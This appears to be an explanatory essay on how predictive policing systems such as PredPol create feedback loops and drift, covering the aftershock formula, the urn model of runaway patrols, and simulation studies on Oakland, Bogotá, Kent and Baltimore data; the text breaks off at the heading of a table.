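# Feedback loops and drift in predictive policing systems that face adaptive offenders

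## Predictive systems in policing and the data they learn from

Predictive policing is the use of statistical models to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved in it, so that police can act beforehand. It relies on the familiar finding in criminology that a small share of places and people account for much of the crime that police record. According to a 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, the term caught on in the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, funded seven police agencies to develop models. This work produced two kinds of prediction. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will enter police records, and police use it to direct patrols. Person-based prediction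 attaches a score or a flag to a person or vehicle.

Unlike a weather forecast, a crime forecast can affect what it predicts. If police send a car to an area because of a forecast, the car may deter a burglary, or its crew may come upon a drug deal that nobody would have reported. Either outcome changes the police data used to make the next forecast. Offenders also react, some by waiting until the car has gone.

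### One day in a place-based system

PredPol, the best-known commercial system, came out of research that its developers published in some detail. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how the software ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between late 2011 and early 2013. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisors, so the paper is a good source on how the software worked but a less reliable one on how effective it was.

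The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Once an hour, software on the police server sent the date, time, type and address of each new crime report to outside computers, which converted the address into map coordinates. At 4 a.m. a program refitted the model to the previous 365 days of reports and scored every cell in a grid of 150-metre squares. The twenty highest-scoring cells in each division became boxes on a map, which commanders printed and officers received at roll call.

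Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time between calls and to use their own judgement once there. Visits averaged about twenty minutes, and officers logged their arrival and departure on the terminal in the car. Meanwhile, victims phoned in crimes, officers wrote up what they were told or saw, and any report of a target crime went into the data for the next 4 a.m. run.

The program could move its boxes every shift, but most stayed in place. In the Southwest division, 97 percent of its boxes recurred the next day and 62 percent recurred thirty days later. On randomly chosen days, officers instead patrolled boxes drawn by a crime analyst, of which only 27 percent recurred the next day and 3 percent after thirty days. The program's makers promoted it for following fast-changing crime, but it often sent officers back to the same blocks because of the formula behind its scores.

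### The aftershock formula

The model comes from seismology. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more earthquakes nearby, and burglaries show a similar pattern. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) fitted an earthquake model to 5,376 reported residential burglaries from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. The model classified about 13 percent of them as "aftershocks" of an earlier burglary, and roughly 63 percent of those aftershocks struck the same house. The usual explanation is that burglars return to an area because they already know the weak points of its targets.

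The version in the Los Angeles trial gives each grid cell a rate:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the model's predicted crime rate in cell $n$ at time $t$, which the program uses to rank the cells. The background rate $\mu_n$ is the cell's steady level, which the program estimates from a year of records. The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the cell, and $t - t_n^i$ is the time since the $i$-th such crime, which occurred at $t_n^i$. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and $\omega$ is the rate at which the extra risk fades.

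Suppose, for illustration, that a cell has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, about seven a year, with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day. Just after a burglary, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate. This addition halves within a week and falls to 0.001 after a month. A cell with a background rate of 0.05 outranks this one the whole time, even if it has had no burglaries for weeks. A block with a long record of crime therefore keeps its box, while a block with one recent burglary may get one for a few days or not at all.

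Police reports don't come labelled as background or aftershock, so the program has to estimate that as well. It starts from a guess at $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ and works out, for each crime, the probability that it arose from the background and the probability that each earlier crime in the cell triggered it. Then it resets the three quantities to fit those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. (Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization.)

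The formula has no term for patrols. In the model, a chain of aftershocks dies out by itself as long as $\theta$ is below 1. On a real street, police may also break the chain, and Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves this out. They end the 2015 paper by suggesting that future versions might include patrol times and locations, to "close the feedback loop between officers, criminals, and the algorithms". Without such a term, the data look the same whether heavy patrolling kept a month quiet or nobody wanted to steal, and the cell's score falls in both cases.

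### Recorded crime and true crime

Every quantity in the formula comes from past records, so its output depends heavily on how crimes get recorded. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which victims or witnesses tell the police about, from discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves. They point out that PredPol forecasts where incidents of either kind will be recorded, not where crime will happen.

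Ensign and colleagues write the flow of data from a neighbourhood $A$ as $w_d d_A + w_r r_A$, where $d_A$ is the rate at which officers who visit $A$ discover incidents, $r_A$ is the rate at which residents report them, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_r$, which add up to 1, set how much each kind counts. If no officer goes to $A$, the first term drops out. The model's choice of where to send officers therefore affects the first term directly, but it does not affect the second if residents call the police equally often whether or not officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues make this assumption and warn that it is a strong one. The larger the share of discovered incidents, the more the data depend on where the model has already sent officers, and the researchers prove that in a simple model this can drive patrols far from the true distribution of crime.

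That share depends on the offence. A burglary victim has reason to call the police. Drug possession usually has no one who would call, so it enters the records mainly when an officer stops and searches somebody. If patrols move, recorded possession will tend to move with them, while the map of recorded burglary should change little, apart from any burglaries the patrols deter.

In Oakland, California, police drug records can differ between areas far more than estimated drug use does. Ensign and colleagues compared the region with the most police records, 609 incidents, with a randomly chosen region that had 7, a ratio of 87. Estimates from public-health data put daily drug use in the first region at only about 1.6 times the level in the second. The comparison is an extreme one because they deliberately chose the region with the most records. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the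 Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that works with statistics on abuses, also acknowledges that the estimates count drug users where they live, and people do not always use drugs at home. However, people would have to travel a great deal to use drugs for this to explain the gap between the two ratios.

Burglary records are still incomplete. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, cites federal survey figures for 2020 showing that victims reported 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than people earning $25,000 or less. A burglary map can therefore be inaccurate from the start, although it mostly lacks a mechanism by which patrols would make later maps less accurate.

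PredPol (2019) stated in a blog post that its data came "directly from the victim of the crime itself". But experts and police told The Markup that departments set up an automatic feed that included incidents from officers as well as from the public. The deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, said the feed there combined 911 calls with arrests at a housing complex, a few of them for trespassing. PredPol's chief executive said the company advised clients to leave out offences "without clear victimization that can include officer discretion", including drug offences. Four agencies still used the software to forecast drug crime, and the police chief of one of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, could not recall any such advice. PredPol's description of its data fits the company's recommended use of the software better than the way some departments used it.

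### Persons, and models that stand still

Person-based systems depend on police attention in much the same way. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being party to violence, as shooter or victim. When a flag leads officers to stop someone, they may find something and record it. If they do not stop an unflagged person carrying the same thing, they record nothing. If developers later use stop outcomes to improve the flag, they have outcomes only for the people officers stopped.

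This matters most under retraining, which means fitting a model again on data that include what happened after its own earlier predictions. PredPol did this every night. At the other extreme, an agency fits a model once and then leaves it alone. A risk map built from bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings comes close to this, since arrests do not change where the map shows those features, but only until someone refits the weights on new crime data. In between, a model with fixed parameters can still respond to the consequences of its own predictions if it keeps receiving new police records. If the LAPD had permanently frozen $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$, each new incident would still have entered the sum in the formula and raised its cell's score for a while.

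### What patrols and offenders do to the data

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and crime, that makes a model's predictions less valid. For example, if residents of a district become less willing to call the police, ten burglary reports there represent more burglaries than they used to.

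Displacement is the movement of crime to another place, time, target, method or offence in response to enforcement, as when a thief who sees a patrol car tries the next street or comes back at night. Crime can also fall beyond the places that received extra enforcement, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Both effects change the crime records in the model's data, even for cells that no officer visited.

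They also make it hard to judge whether a prediction was right. In the Southwest division, 4.7 percent of target crimes fell inside the program's boxes on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9 percent on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected such a decline, since patrols should suppress some of the crime in the boxes, but the difference (46 of 986 crimes versus 38 of 981) could easily be due to chance. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) faces a related problem. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the records don't show whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol worked, and most departments had no usable data on which boxes their officers had visited.

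Offenders are adaptive mostly in the limited sense that they respond to enforcement they can see or learn about, which is enough to change the data even if they have never heard of the algorithm. Few burglars are adversaries in the computer security sense, studying a system and feeding it inputs chosen to defeat it. Many offenders are opportunists who take what is in front of them. In the scenario Mohler and colleagues offer for how patrols prevent crime, an offender who lives or works nearby sees an officer, decides to lie low, and perhaps stays in for longer if the officer is there again a few hours later. They believe the method works this way but did not test it. Some offenders do plan around the police, and officials worry about them. A lawyer for the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm to The Markup that it used PredPol, saying that hypothetically he wouldn't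 want would-be criminals to outwit the software.

### What is still in use

PredPol began around 2010 as a collaboration between the LAPD and the University of California, Los Angeles. Between 2018 and early 2021 it sent more than 5.9 million predictions to the 38 US agencies that The Markup analysed. The LAPD dropped it in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. That same year, the company's home city of Santa Cruz banned predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. In August 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, announced that it was taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and Geolitica was to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking had earlier acquired a rival product, HunchLab, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that bundling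 such tools makes it easier for a city that buys one to end up with several.

The prominent person-based programmes have also ended. Los Angeles shut down its LASER programme in 2019, and Chicago retired its list the same year. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office repeatedly sent deputies to visit people an algorithm had marked as likely offenders, and their families. The office settled a federal lawsuit in 2024 and is barred from running anything similar again.

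The R Street Institute finds that standalone predictive policing has largely receded, while vendors include prediction in wider suites and in real-time crime centres, where police pool camera feeds and other data. SoundThinking (2026) still lists ResourceRouter, its tool for directing patrols, among its trademarks, which suggests but doesn't prove that the tool is still on sale.

The newest evidence of person-based prediction concerns drivers. The Associated Press revealed in 2025 that the US Border Patrol runs software over its licence-plate records to flag vehicles whose travel patterns look suspicious. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, thinks such stops are becoming more common. He cites a woman on a multi-state road trip in September 2025 who was pulled over by an officer and told that her driving pattern had been flagged. One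 such account cannot establish a trend, but there is other reporting. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed findings by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the local officer cites a minor traffic violation as the reason, the stop may be recorded as ordinary traffic enforcement, and anyone who later trains a model on those records will have no way to tell that a prediction caused it.

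## Why a model trained on police discoveries returns to the same places

Runaway feedback is a loop that drives patrols far from the true distribution of crime. An earlier simulation had produced it by applying PredPol's formula to drug data from Oakland, and Ensign and colleagues set out to prove why it happens. They reduce the system to two areas, one officer and an urn of coloured balls, a model that leaves out a lot but is simple enough to solve exactly.

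### Two areas and one officer

An urn stands for the police records, with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to spend the day in the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn before the next draw. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ensign and colleagues want this share to settle at A's true share of crime. Whether police should be sent to areas in proportion to crime is a separate question. They first assume that all records come from the officer's own discoveries, and that an officer in an area finds crime at the true local rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$.

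Suppose the urn holds $N$ balls and a share $x$ of them are red. A red ball arrives with probability $x\lambda_A$ and raises the share by $(1-x)/(N+1)$. A black ball arrives with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B$ and lowers it by $x/(N+1)$. The average change in a day is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = \frac{x(1-x)\,(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)}{N+1}$$

The sign of this expression depends only on which area has the higher rate. The current split of patrols affects the size of the step but not its direction, so the direction stays the same even when an area already gets more than its share.

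### Equal crime rates

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the average change in the urn's share of red is zero, whatever the current share. An urn that is 90 percent red therefore has no tendency to move back towards half. The share still moves by chance, because each discovery makes the next draw slightly more likely to pick the same area, but the steps get smaller as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles.

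The urn's long-run share of red balls is random, and follows a beta distribution with parameters $n_r$ and $n_b$, the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The more balls it starts with, the closer the long-run share tends to be to the starting share. Oakland's two regions with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. If drug use were identical in both, an urn with those starting numbers would almost always settle within about three or four percentage points of 62 percent for the first region. If the first region were instead paired with the randomly chosen region, which had 7 incidents, it would end up with about 99 percent of the patrols, again with no difference in drug use.

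If an officer instead chose between the two areas each morning by tossing a fair coin, both would get regular visits, and the records would gradually show that their crime rates were equal.

### A small difference in crime

When the rates differ, the average change always favours the area with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. A fair division would send the officer to B about 52 percent of the time. Instead, the share of visits to B tends to 100 percent with probability 1, regardless of the starting balls.

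This holds in the limit, but the urn can take an extremely long time to approach it. Sariev, Fortini and Petrone prove in *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) that the weaker colour's share shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$ after $n$ draws, where $\gamma$ is 1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one. At 10 and 11 percent, $\gamma$ is 1/11, so halving A's share takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as many days. If A still had 40 percent of the visits after one year, its share would fall to 20 percent after roughly two thousand years. A wider gap speeds this up. For the first two Oakland regions, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, halving the weaker region's share takes about 19 times as many days.

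Real systems tend to converge faster because, like PredPol, they drop old data. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues ran a version of the urn in which every ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each round. This keeps the urn small, so new discoveries continue to affect where the officer goes. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days with the Oakland rates, the urns converged on sending the officer only to the first region. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls disappear, although by Sariev and colleagues' rate such an urn should take far longer to converge fully.

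Dropping old data also makes the outcome depend more on luck. With crime rates near 10 percent and 1 percent of balls disappearing each day, the urn would hold only about ten balls. A run of bad luck could easily remove every ball of one colour. The officer would then never visit the area that colour represents, so no more balls of that colour would be added, even if that area had more crime than the other.

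### Adding reports from residents

Most police data also include reported incidents. The fuller model includes them, using the discovery rates $d$, reporting rates $r$ and weights $w_d$ and $w_r$ from the formula for a neighbourhood's data. On average, a visit to A adds $w_d d_A + w_r r_A$ red balls and, because B's residents still report crime, $w_r r_B$ black balls. A visit to B adds an average of $w_r r_A$ red balls and $w_d d_B + w_r r_B$ black balls.

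The urn now settles where A's share of the incoming balls equals its share of the balls already there. Written out, that condition is a quadratic equation:

$$w_d(d_B - d_A)\,x^2 + \big[w_d(d_A - d_B) - w_r(r_A + r_B)\big]\,x + w_r r_A = 0$$

If there are two solutions between 0 and 1, the share of balls in the urn converges to the one where the left-hand side slopes downwards. This follows from a theorem in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010), which also establishes that the starting balls affect the long-run share only if the two rates are equal and all the data are discoveries. Once any reports come in from both areas, the effect of a biased starting record wears off, though this may take a long time.

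For Oakland, Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents both record incidents at the true rates, so $d_A = r_A = 3.69$ and $d_B = r_B = 2.82$. The first region has 56.7 percent of the crime in the pair. With equal weights of one half, the equation becomes

$$-0.435\,x^2 - 2.82\,x + 1.845 = 0$$

and its solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. The first region gets 59.9 percent of the patrols, about three points too many. At that split, the average day adds 2.95 balls for the first region and 1.98 for the second, which is again 59.9 percent, so the urn stays put.

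| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the first region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% (its true share of crime) |
| 0.25 | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 65.7% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues simulated only the weights of one half and 1. The other rows, including the 77.6 percent at nine tenths, are calculations from their formula. Their paper also gives a shortcut for cases where reports dominate, but in this example it overstates the distortion, giving a share of about 65 percent at a weight of one half.

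Most of the damage appears at the bottom of the table, where discovered data has the most weight. Raising that weight from zero to one half worsens the result by three percentage points, which is probably less than the error from patchy reporting in most cities. Raising it from nine tenths to 1 worsens the result by more than twenty points. A police department therefore learns little from knowing that its system has a feedback loop unless it also knows what share of its data comes from officers' own discoveries.

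The weight is higher than the share of records that are discoveries, because an officer discovers incidents in only one area a day while reports come from both. In the Oakland example, about a third of the records are discoveries at a weight of one half, and about 83 percent are at nine tenths. To find its place in the table, a department would have to count its own records by source for each offence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) identifies offences that police discover through stop and search as more exposed to the loop than offences people report. Drug possession, the offence behind the Oakland figures, belongs near the bottom of the table and burglary near the top.

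The error also depends on how much crime differs between the areas. At half weight, an area with three times as much crime as its neighbour gets 82 percent of the patrols but has only 75 percent of the crime, a larger error than in the Oakland pair. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback does little harm when areas have similar amounts of crime, but that a forecast is then of little use.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) finds that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias, and the urn model can do all three. When crime rates are equal and there are no reports, it preserves any initial imbalance in the records. When the rates differ, it exaggerates the difference. When the rates are equal and reports are accurate, it slowly corrects the initial imbalance. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some discovered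 incidents from heavily patrolled areas, which removes the distortion in their model.

### If residents do not report equally

The mixed case gives a milder result partly because Ensign and colleagues assume that reports track true crime. They call this one of their most crucial assumptions and suspect that the urn model would be further from the right answer without it.

If two areas have the same amount of crime and officers discover it at the same rate in both, but residents of A report it twice as often, the equation reduces to $x = r_A/(r_A + r_B)$. Reports still stabilise the urn, but A gets two thirds of the patrols instead of the correct half, however small the weight on reports, as long as it is above zero.

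Unequal reporting can also skew patrols in the opposite direction to the loop. If residents of the first Oakland region reported half of their incidents and residents of the second reported all of them, a model trained on reports alone would send 40 percent of patrols to the first region. Adding discoveries at equal weight raises that to 44 percent, which is closer to the region's true 56.7 percent share of incidents, because the loop shifts patrols towards the region with more crime and offsets some of the under-reporting.

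In simulations from *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the runaway feedback loop weakened when the area with more crime had a lower reporting rate. When crime was nearly equal but one area's reporting rate was more than twice the other's, the area with less crime could end up with most of the patrols.

FRA also varied how visible crime was to a passing officer. With no crime reports, every patrol could end up in the area with less crime if its crime was easier to see. The urn model would do the same because it depends on the rate at which officers discover crime, which Ensign and colleagues assume equals the true rate. An area where people sell drugs on the pavement can draw more patrols than one where they sell more of them indoors. On balance, assuming accurate records makes the model's results look better than a real department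 should expect.

### If patrols deter crime

The urn model assumes that patrols don't change the crime rate. This makes runaway feedback look more likely than it is for any offence that patrols deter. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, and constant patrolling cuts crime in B by more than about 9 percent, officers there will find less crime than they would in A. Patrols will then settle into a split between the two areas instead of all going to B. For the first two Oakland regions, the reduction would have to be larger, about 24 percent.

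At the in-between point, officers find crime at equal rates in both areas, but this point may not reflect how much crime each area would have without patrols. Patrols also don't always settle into a stable pattern. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response (2026)* simulates police who respond to burglary data after a delay. They suppress the current hot spot but arrive too late to stop another from forming elsewhere, so crime keeps oscillating. In such a city, the model would send police to one place after another rather than always to the same place.

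Deterrence does less to correct a model of drug possession if people mostly keep using drugs out of sight. Runaway feedback is therefore most plausible for offences that officers have to discover and that patrols do little to prevent.

### If there are many areas

The two-area result extends to more areas, because Sariev and colleagues' theorem covers urns with any number of colours. The colour with the highest expected reinforcement takes over, and if several tie for the lead, they share the urn in random proportions. One area out of hundreds could therefore draw every patrol, which is worse than one out of two. If the leading areas have nearly equal rates, however, it would take a very long time for one to dominate, as in the example of 10 and 11 percent.

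The urn model exaggerates the loop in one respect, because its officer discovers crime only where the draw sends him. Ordinary police work includes answering calls elsewhere, which keeps adding some discoveries from places the forecast does not favour. Officers in the Los Angeles trial, for example, visited their boxes only between calls and could discover crime anywhere along the way. But the loop can also appear on a more realistic map. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing (2026)*, set in Baltimore, patrols covered the neighbourhoods more evenly on the first day than about a year later.

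### If police go only to the top of the list

Under a weighted draw, the officer still goes to B one day in ten even at 90 percent red, and may find something there. These visits are exploration, in which some enforcement goes to places the model does not favour in order to learn about them. PredPol instead marked only the highest-scoring cells, and the simulated police in *FairSense (2025)* concentrate on the top fifty, so a cell just below the cut gets no extra patrols.

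In the urn model, a top-of-the-list rule sends the officer every day to whichever area has more balls. If only discoveries add balls, the area that starts ahead stays ahead forever, even if the other has ten times as much crime. If accurate reports also add balls at half weight, the other area can catch up only if it has more than twice as much crime, because the patrolled area collects balls from both discoveries and reports. In the version with weighted chance, the same reports held the Oakland error to three points. The weighted-chance assumption makes the loop look much milder than it would be under a top-of-the-list rule.

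Research on learning algorithms describes the same danger. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit (2018)* studies algorithms that always take the option that currently looks best and receive results only for the options they take. It gives predictive policing as an example and warns that too little exploration can cause "a catastrophic failure to learn".

FRA's second simulation had 25 neighbourhoods with identical true crime, but the records for five of them started with 50 percent more crime. The simulation concentrated patrols on the top five. After a year, the estimates for those five had risen and the rest had fallen. When FRA started again with accurate records of unequal crime, the system still came to overestimate crime in the top neighbourhoods. FRA had concluded from its two-area simulations that the initial distribution of patrols was the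 least relevant factor, but the historical records dominated the result when patrols went to the top neighbourhoods. This difference makes sense because the two-area simulations assigned patrols by a weighted draw, which, unlike a cut-off, keeps bringing in new evidence from every area.

The forecasting method can have a similar effect even without a cut-off. FRA simulated two areas with equal crime and an initial 20–80 split of patrols. When police followed the recorded proportions, the split didn't change. When FRA used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, one area had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. When the patrols also started out equal, each area ended up with all of them in five of ten runs, after between 75 and more than 400 weeks, because the classifier amplified random differences in the data. FRA adds that in practice people would question the forecasts before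 one area received every patrol. That is plausible, but less so for a modest excess that nobody can see in the records.

Research on repeated retraining gives a more general condition for when such a process settles. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, summarise the result with a quantity $\rho = L\beta/\gamma$. Here $L$ measures how much the data change when the model changes, $\beta$ how strongly a change in the data affects the fit, and $\gamma$ how firmly the data determine the best model (it is unrelated to the $\gamma$ of the urn). If $\rho$ is below 1, each retraining reduces the distance between any two models to at most $\rho$ times its previous value, so all starting models converge to the same point. Without these conditions, retraining can diverge. Threshold-based decisions violate them because a tiny change in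 a cell's score can push it over the threshold and abruptly change where police collect data.

Forecasts may be wrong even if they no longer change when the model is retrained. Farina and Perdomo call a model stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. An urn model that sends every patrol to B can meet this definition, because all its new records come from B and retraining on them gives the same forecast. A department that checks only whether its forecasts have stopped changing, or whether they match the latest records, would find nothing wrong.

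## Simulations of the feedback loop on city data

The urn proof covers two areas and one officer. Other researchers have simulated the loop with maps, crime records or surveys from real cities to see whether it still appears and whom it affects. Most of them used PredPol's formula, since few other vendors have published theirs. They made very different assumptions about what officers find and what victims report, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

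### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the Oakland simulation that Ensign and colleagues later tried to explain. They applied PredPol's formula to the city's police records of drug crime to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use by applying rates from a national health survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

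Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Estimated drug use varied mainly with population density. The formula would have sent police to the areas where arrests were concentrated, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

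This first run had no feedback, because the forecasts did not affect the records. The model reproduced a pattern already in the data. To add the loop, Lum and Isaac simulated 2011 again and raised the number of observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the formula sent officers. The extra crimes entered the data for later days. Compared with the first run, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

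The 20 percent is an assumption, and it guarantees some feedback in any model that scores places by their past records. It also limits the feedback, because the extra discoveries are only a fifth of each day's real records. A square that the formula picks every day ends up with 1.2 times its real total and can't keep growing like the winning colour in the urn. The simulation shows the direction of the loop on a real map but gives little idea of its size.

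Critics of Lum and Isaac's study mostly objected to its use of drug crime. PredPol said it did not forecast drug offences, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study applied the published formula to Oakland data rather than using PredPol's actual predictions. HRDAG replied that Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent check, and that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. These replies are fair, but they do not address burglary or robbery, where most records come from victims.

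### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied a model that learns only from victims' reports. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, covering all 19 urban districts in the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had reported it to the police.

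They used these rates to generate six years of artificial crime on a grid of one-kilometre cells, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They fitted one model to all the crimes and another to only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, both models picked the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime, about 6 percent of the city, and the researchers compared these with the true top 50. They repeated the whole process 50 times. The artificial crimes and the forecasts used the same kind of self-exciting formula, which minimised errors from a badly chosen model.

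The model fitted to all the crime did well in every district, but the model fitted to reported crime was inaccurate where reporting was unusually low or high. In Usaquén, 18 of every 100 residents had been victims and about 2.3 had reported it, compared with 13 and 3.6 in Kennedy. The reports model predicted 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot.

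This simulation has no patrols and therefore no feedback loop. A live system using the same reports would start with these errors, before officers had discovered any crimes. Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong cells because a single rate for each district doesn't account for differences in reporting between its cells.

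The figures for single districts are too uncertain to justify their decimal places. If the survey sampled the districts evenly, Usaquén's reporting rate is based on about 95 victims, a dozen of whom had gone to the police. The general effect requires reporting to differ between districts, but it doesn't require that rate to be exact.

It is also hard to guess which districts would lose out in another city. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study by Xie and Lauritsen in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where victim and offender were both Black, against 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Few cities have a survey as detailed as Bogotá's for checking reporting rates. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing a district's reporting profile with those of districts that have similar crime records, but warns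 that a mismatch does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Hot spots from evenly spread crime

Bogotá's errors came from flawed records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) used a simulation of Kent, in England, to test whether hot spots would also form when the records had no pattern. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, they ran PredPol's formula on three datasets: random crime spread evenly over the map, mostly even crime with two hot spots added, and real records from Kent. This description comes from *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the Baltimore study by Semsar and colleagues. Police went to the ten top-ranked regions, and after 48 days clearer hot spots had formed in all three cases. No hot spots formed in the random case when Chapman and colleagues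 removed the feedback.

They blamed the model, particularly its theory that one successful burglary encourages another nearby. Semsar and colleagues doubt this. Only ten regions could receive police, so ten would have stood out even if the model had given every region the same score. Removing the feedback also changed the model's input data but not the model itself. Both objections seem right. The hot spots may depend on the combination of the model's formula, the limit of ten regions and the records fed back into it, and the experiment did not vary these one at a time.

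FRA's simulation of a fictional city overestimated crime in the top neighbourhoods even with accurate records, and it did the same for the top 20 cells on a larger map of 138. FRA assumed that a police visit makes an officer five times as likely to detect a crime, and that this factor is the same in every neighbourhood. Lum and Isaac had added only a fifth to the records. Because these assumptions differ so much, neither simulation shows how fast the loop would run in a real city. FRA presents its simulation as a study of how loops form and does not claim to assess any system in use.

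### Three programs in Baltimore

None of these studies compared a predictive model with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which a police department would probably use instead. In hot-spot mapping, analysts map past crimes and commanders send officers where those crimes are densest. The Baltimore study makes this comparison and also simulates where officers go and what they find.

Its three programs each divided the same officers among the city's neighbourhoods. One used PredPol's formula from the Los Angeles trial. The other two used kernel density estimation, a standard way to draw a crime map, which places a small smooth bump on every recorded crime and adds them up. One used the past month of records, which is closest to ordinary practice, and the other started with a full year to match the data PredPol received.

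The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, the program placed its officers and the simulation went through the crimes that Baltimore had really recorded for that date. If a neighbourhood had $k$ officers, they detected each crime there with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.5)^k$$

One officer therefore caught half the crimes in a neighbourhood, two caught three quarters and three caught seven eighths. In half the settings, residents also reported each crime with probability 0.4, a figure based on national survey data. Only crimes that were detected or reported went into the records, which the program used to place officers the next day.

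Semsar and colleagues ran this simulation with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports, and with all types of crime or only aggravated assault. They averaged 20 runs for each of the eight combinations.

PredPol did best on average. Its accuracy, the share of crimes that officers detected, was the highest in seven of the eight settings and second highest in the other. It treated individual neighbourhoods most evenly in six settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police relative to crime. The one-month map was the least accurate in six settings and the least even across neighbourhoods in all eight. The one-year map usually had the widest racial gap.

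PredPol's lead may not last, however. On the first day it was the most accurate in four settings. On the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. A single day's crimes are a thin basis for a ranking, since all 20 runs replay the same ones, but the trends over the full 300 days also count against PredPol. This table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse:

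| Measure that worsened over 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
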